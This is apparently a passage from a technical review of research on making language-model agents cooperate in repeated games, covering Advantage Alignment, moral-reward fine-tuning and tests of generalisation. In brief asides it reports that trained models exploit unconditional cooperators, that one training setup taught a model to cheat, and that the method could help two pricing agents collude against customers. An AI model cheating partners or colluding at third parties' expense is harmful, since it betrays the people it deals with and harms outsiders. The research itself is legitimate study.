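Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and an action leaves the agent 1 worse off and its partner 3 better off. If the agent's only earlier advantage was +2 in the previous round, wₜ is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.81. The credit is −1 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.43, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the generous action. If the earlier advantage was −2, wₜ is −0.81 and the credit is −3.43, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it.

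The past matters because the partner can learn from it. If the partner benefits the agent and the agent then treats it well, the partner's earlier action earns a higher return, so the partner has a reason to repeat it. Responding to harm with harm gives the partner a reason to stop. The formula follows from maximising the agent's own return, since the agent's generosity encourages its partner to benefit it in the future.

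Duque and colleagues prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push agents away from one. This keeps good outcomes stable, but permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the term does not help agents leave it once they have settled there.

In the original experiments, small neural networks learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. The method also worked in a version of Coins and in Commons Harvest.

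### Reciprocal language models

To use Advantage Alignment with language models, Piche and colleagues calculated the advantages by comparing games with the same random seed, as before. They also saved earlier versions of each model and used them in about half of the training games, because a model that plays only with its latest version can forget how to deal with other kinds of partner.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with eight random seeds. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split:

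| First model | Second model | First model's reward | Second model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy partner, the reciprocal model earned 26.2, slightly less than a greedy model would have, because it starts by cooperating. The greedy partner earned 30.0, compared with the 41.6 that two reciprocal models earned together, so exploiting a partner no longer earned more than cooperating. A new model trained on its own reward against a fixed reciprocal model learned to cooperate, whereas the same training with GPT-OSS-120B as the partner had taught a model to cheat.

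The reciprocal models also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent (last row). This is consistent with self-interest, because a partner that never retaliates gives them little reason to cooperate.

Split No-Comm gave similar results. Reciprocal pairs earned 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. Against a greedy player, a reciprocal model earned 82.0 and an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either splitting game.

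Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed. Without the alignment term, every run ended in greedy play. Without the saved opponents, rewards in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83. Without the comparison between games with the same seed, rewards in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27. (These figures come from three seeds, so the starting values differ slightly from those above.)

### Where reciprocity failed

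Two of the eight seeds behind the 41.6 average turned greedy. If those pairs earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. Piche and colleagues attribute the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which led to bad updates and garbled answers. A developer would have to test each trained model before relying on it.

The method did not transfer easily to another model family either. All three runs of Olmo 3 7B broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. These runs reused the earlier settings, so tuning them for Olmo may fix this. The method is also sensitive to the choice of β. Models become greedy if β is too small, but if it is too large they can learn to do badly, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive one.

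The calculation uses both players' advantages, so training requires both players' rewards, although the trained model acts only on what it can observe. A single developer training copies of its own model has this data, but two companies with competing agents might not share it. All three games had only two players. In a larger group, an agent that punishes one free-rider may also harm everyone else.

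Reciprocity protects only the players in the game. Advantage Alignment could also help two sellers keep prices high, because their customers' losses appear in neither Aₜ nor Bₜ.

### Fine-tuning on moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed the reward instead of the learning rule. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a very small language model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the other player received 0. The prompt showed the payoffs and both players' last moves. It called the two possible moves "action1" and "action2", and the model received a reward of −6 for any other answer.

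They compared four rewards: the model's own game reward, the utilitarian and deontological rewards from their tabular work (with the penalty for defecting after the partner cooperated reduced from 5 to 3), and the game reward combined with that penalty. They always prompted the model to get the highest possible score, so training on the moral rewards had to override that instruction.

Each model trained for 1,000 episodes, either against tit-for-tat or against another learning model. The results against tit-for-tat were:

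| Training reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Game reward | Defects |
| Utilitarian | Cooperates |
| Deontological | Almost never defects after its partner cooperated, and mostly cooperates |
| Game reward and penalty | Cooperates and defects about equally, but avoids defecting after its partner cooperated |

Like the selfish tabular learner, the selfish model missed the higher return from cooperating steadily with tit-for-tat.

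The combined reward is the most interesting one for protection against exploitation. Its penalty of 3 cuts the reward for defecting on a cooperator from 4 to 1, while cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting still earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to exploit a cooperator (greed) but keeps the incentive to avoid being exploited (fear). If the partner repeats its last move, the model does best to copy that move, a defence that a purely utilitarian model lacks.

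When two models learned at the same time, those with the utilitarian and combined rewards defected slightly more than they had against tit-for-tat. Models with the game and deontological rewards behaved similarly in both settings.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral training could undo selfish training. They trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. Selfish play declined, but by the end of training these models cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward throughout. In later tests, the two groups played similarly. The selfish strategy was therefore reversible, at least in a small model after brief selfish training.

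To use a utilitarian reward, a developer has to know the partner's payoff or have a good estimate of it. The deontological penalty requires knowing only the partner's last move, so it is easier to use where agents cannot see each other's rewards.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning. The examples are the best choices for a selfish player and for a morally motivated player in a prisoner's dilemma where the players take turns. This avoids the instability of two models learning at once, but it requires calculating the best choices beforehand.

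### Whether moral training carries over

Tennant and colleagues tested whether their models applied the principle they learned in one game to four other two-player games, including Chicken and the stag hunt. They gave the moves new names and used an opponent that played at random.

The deontological model followed its norm and almost never defected after its opponent had cooperated. The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, even a coordination game where maximising the total payoff sometimes requires defection, so it did poorly there by its own standard. It had learned to cooperate, which maximised the total payoff in the training game, rather than to maximise the total payoff in whatever game it played.

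Another test suggests that the models had partly learned to associate labels with moves. Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels and found that the models' behaviour changed. They concluded that the models could not reason about the labels in reverse. The training also affected the models' responses to unrelated prompts that used the same labels, especially those that mentioned a game.

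*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the moral principles generalise. The objection is fair, because all of the games are small payoff tables with two moves. The utilitarian model's failure shows that one of the two principles did not generalise even to these similar games.

*Pedagogical Games* reports transfer between much less similar tasks. Fine-tuning language models with moral rewards on numerical games with no moral language reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. But this worked only when the models trained on repeated public goods games, not two-player games of reciprocity, and the difficulty of the games matched the model's ability. If this result holds more widely, the two-player prisoner's dilemma is a poor game for teaching a model to behave well elsewhere.
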